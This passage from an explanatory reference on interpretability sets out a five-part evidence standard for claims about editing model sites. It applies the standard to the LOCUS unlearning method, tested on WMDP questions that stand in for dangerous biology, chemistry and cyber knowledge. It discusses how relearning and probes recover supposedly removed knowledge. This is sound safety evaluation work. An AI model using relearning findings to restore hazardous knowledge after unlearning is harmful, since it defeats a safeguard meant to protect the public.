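Strict rules could also discourage exploratory work, where researchers need freedom to follow up weak signals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work for this reason. The exemption is sensible as long as researchers present the sites they find only as candidates.

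### Five claims and how to test them

The following standard is this reference's own synthesis, and none of the three papers proposes it. It lists five claims that people make about an intervention at a site, with the least evidence each one needs:

| Claim | Minimum test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The behaviour changed. | Compare the model before and after on new prompts, including rewordings and other question formats. Test unrelated abilities too. | The old behaviour is as common as before on the new prompts. |
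| 2. Changing this site is enough to cause the change. | Make only the changes at this site, and leave the rest of the original model alone. | Most of the effect disappears. |
| 3. This site is a better place to intervene than others. | Repeat the intervention at 20 or more random sites of the same size and similar depth, optimizing and tuning it at each one. | Random sites often do as well. |
| 4. The site carries the concept in normal operation. | Swap the site's whole activation, in both directions, between ordinary prompts that differ in the concept. If nothing changes, repeat with possible substitutes disabled. | The swaps still have no effect, or they transfer something other than the concept. |
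| 5. The intervention removed the knowledge from storage. | Run relearning tests and compare the results with a model that never learned the material. Also train on unrelated data. | The knowledge returns faster than the other model learns it, or returns without anyone teaching it. |

Claims further down the table are harder to establish, but each needs its own test. In the small network, y = min(1, a + b + c), setting the incoming weight of c to −2 passes the first two tests. It fails the other three because an equally large change at a or b works just as well, c never carried x, and the original behaviour would return completely if unrelated training halved c's weight.

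Now suppose someone sets the weights of a and b to 0 instead. The pair carried x before this edit, and the edit removes x from storage. But the pair is no better as an edit site than a and c, because lowering the weights of a and c by 1 each also makes y 0, and the total change is the same size. Editing the true storage site can therefore work no better than editing other sites. If a site does no better than random controls, that refutes the claim that it is an especially good place to intervene, but not the claim that it stores the concept.

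Researchers should optimize the edit at every site because a fixed procedure may suit the chosen site better, as it did in the work on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They should also choose the site on one set of prompts and compare it with random sites on another. Otherwise, the chosen site could outperform the others only because it happened to do well on the prompts used to pick it.

The test for removal can refute the claim but can't fully establish it, because a new relearning method might still recover the knowledge. Researchers also have no version of an ordinary model that never learned the material, so they would usually need to train a smaller one on filtered data. The best supporting evidence comes from knowing the storage site in advance, either because researchers planted the knowledge there or because training confined it to weights that the developer later deleted.

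Before running any of the five tests, researchers can use saliency and other attribution scores to choose which sites to try, provided the scores change when they randomize the model's weights. It's worth also testing some random low-scoring sites, in case the scores missed a relevant one.

### How much a successful edit should change our beliefs

Even a test that most random sites fail may provide little evidence about a particular site. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, 5 of 24 random attention heads in Alpaca-7B could steer truthfulness as well as full fine-tuning. Suppose we now test one of the model's 1,024 heads because someone thinks it's the true site of truthfulness, and it passes. By Bayes' rule,

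odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | true site) / P(pass | not the site).

The probability that the true site passes can't be more than 1. If we estimate the probability that any other head passes as 5/24, the fraction is at most

1 / (5/24) = 24/5 = 4.8.

If exactly one head is the true site, and all heads are equally likely to be it before the test, the odds for our head start at 1 to 1,023. A pass raises them to at most 4.8 to 1,023, a probability of about 0.5%.

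We can check this by counting. If 5/24 of the other 1,023 heads would pass, there are about 213 false candidates plus the true one, so our head is one of about 214 that look equally good.

The estimate of 5/24 comes from a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 7% to 42%, which would put the final probability between roughly 0.2% and 1.4%. A single pass would make our head more likely than not to be the site only if fewer than 1 in 1,023 of the other heads passed, and a sample of 24 random heads is far too small to show that.

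Good evidence from other sources would help. If patching had already narrowed the search to 16 heads, and we were sure the true one was among them, the odds would start at 1 to 15. A pass would then raise the probability to at most 4.8/19.8, or 24%, assuming the remaining heads still pass at the same rate as before.

The assumption of exactly one true site may also be wrong. If several heads share the job, or the concept lies along a direction that involves many of them, no single head is the site. The ratio of 4.8 is also a maximum. In the small network the ratio is 1, because every unit passes the editing test whether or not it stores x, so a pass is no evidence of storage.

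### Applying the standard to LOCUS

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, introduced an unlearning method that makes unusually detailed claims about location. They call it LOCUS, and tested it on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method has three stages:

1. Pair each dangerous question with a harmless one on the same topic, and swap activations between them in both directions. Keep the parts of the model where this has the largest effect, narrowing the search from layers to blocks to single weight matrices.
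2. Find the main directions in which the inputs to these matrices differ between paired questions, and remove any overlap with directions that ordinary text uses. Then make each matrix respond less to those directions.
3. Train the model for 100 steps to forget the dangerous material, changing only the 1% of weights in these matrices with the highest attribution scores.

If the columns of Q are the directions from the second stage, and λ is a strength between 0 and 1, that stage replaces each selected matrix W with

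W_new = W(I − λQQᵀ).

This generally changes nearly every entry in the matrix. The edit site is therefore all of the selected matrices, which is much larger than the 1% figure might suggest. Das and Roy use the attribution scores only to choose weights for training, and they base their causal claim on the activation swaps.

Das and Roy also come closer than most to the disclosure that Lin and Liu want. They state three hypotheses about how the model represents dangerous knowledge and describe results that would count against each. But the hypotheses concern how concentrated the knowledge is and whether it can be separated from other abilities, and don't cover the assumptions needed to interpret the swaps.

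The table compares their evidence with the standard:

| Claim | What Das and Roy report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour changed. | In Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, with 95.8% of general ability retained. | Results for rewordings and written answers |
| The site is enough. | The method changed only the selected matrices. | Nothing |
| The site beats others. | The selected sites generally did better than random sets with the same number of matrices or blocks. | p-values, the number of random sets, and separate tuning for each set |
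| The site carries the concept. | Swaps in both directions identified the parts with the largest combined effect. | Separate results for each direction, and a check on what the swaps transfer |
| The knowledge is gone from storage. | Probes did much worse, and relearning was slower than after other methods. | A model that never learned the material |

The behavioural evidence is good, and the effect is fairly selective. When Das and Roy targeted biology in Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 37.8% on biology questions, but only from 61.7% to 61.2% on cybersecurity and from 59.9% to 59.3% on chemistry. Guessing would score 25%, so some biology knowledge probably remained accessible even before any attack. Their plan included five rewordings of each question, but they give no separate results for them. Rewordings matter because, in the experiments with athletes, some models that seemed to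 have lost knowledge of a sport could still identify it when the question format changed.

The comparison with random sites is promising but incomplete. The selected sites' advantage was largest when the edit covered few parts of the model and shrank as it covered more, as one would expect if the search had found sites that matter. Das and Roy give the same p-value formula as the tests on random networks, but they don't report the p-values or how many random sets they drew. They applied the same intervention at the random sites and don't mention retuning it for them. They also don't mention matching the random sites to the selected ones for depth, although in Qwen3-8B the largest swap effects were in the middle-to-late layers. The selected sites may therefore have benefited from a better-tuned edit, a better depth, or both.

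A better control would repeat the second and third stages at 20 random sites, which is feasible on one GPU. The two stages took about 18 minutes for Qwen3-8B, so 20 repeats would take about six hours. Trying four settings at each site would take about a day.

Das and Roy swapped whole activations in both directions, which helps with the claim about carrying, but they then added the two effects together. In the small network, unit a would score 1, because restoring it recovers the output even though removing it does nothing. A unit that was necessary but not sufficient could get the same score. The two cases need different plans, because removing a redundant site leaves its substitute in place.

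The swaps may also transfer something other than dangerous knowledge. The paired questions share a topic but ask different things, and the score measures how strongly the model favours the right answer to the dangerous one. A component that only passes along which question the prompt contains could therefore score highly, even if later weights supply the answer. One could test this by swapping activations between two dangerous questions with different answers, before and after the layer where the answer first becomes readable.

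Das and Roy report that the top 20% of components account for about 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B. This shows that the measured effects are uneven, but it doesn't show that those components hold 58% of the knowledge. Repeated searches found similar components, with an average overlap of 0.74 between the selected sets, where 1 means identical. This is good evidence that the search is repeatable, but a biased search could return the same wrong components every time.

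The evidence on removal is mixed. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a linear probe's accuracy on biology questions fell to about 31.5% after LOCUS, compared with 67% to 68% after two other methods. This suggests that LOCUS changed more than the model's final output. But LOCUS works by weakening linear directions, so it's most likely to pass tests that use linear probes, and a more flexible probe might still find the answers.

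The relearning test suggests that the edit didn't completely remove the knowledge. Das and Roy trained the edited Qwen3-8B on 100 biology questions using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Accuracy rose from 37.8% to 58.4% in 100 steps, 76% of the way back to the original 64.8%. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the unwanted material, the same training restored almost all the lost accuracy. Relearning was therefore slower after LOCUS than after gradient ascent, but without a model that never learned the material for comparison, we can't tell how much the remaining knowledge helped.

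The head start was probably large. A hundred questions can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of different ones, so if the training and test questions didn't overlap, most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the model. Das and Roy don't say explicitly whether the questions overlapped. They use the phrase "internal capability erasure" in one figure caption, but elsewhere they deny having shown irreversible deletion and claim only that recovery is slower, which their relearning results support.
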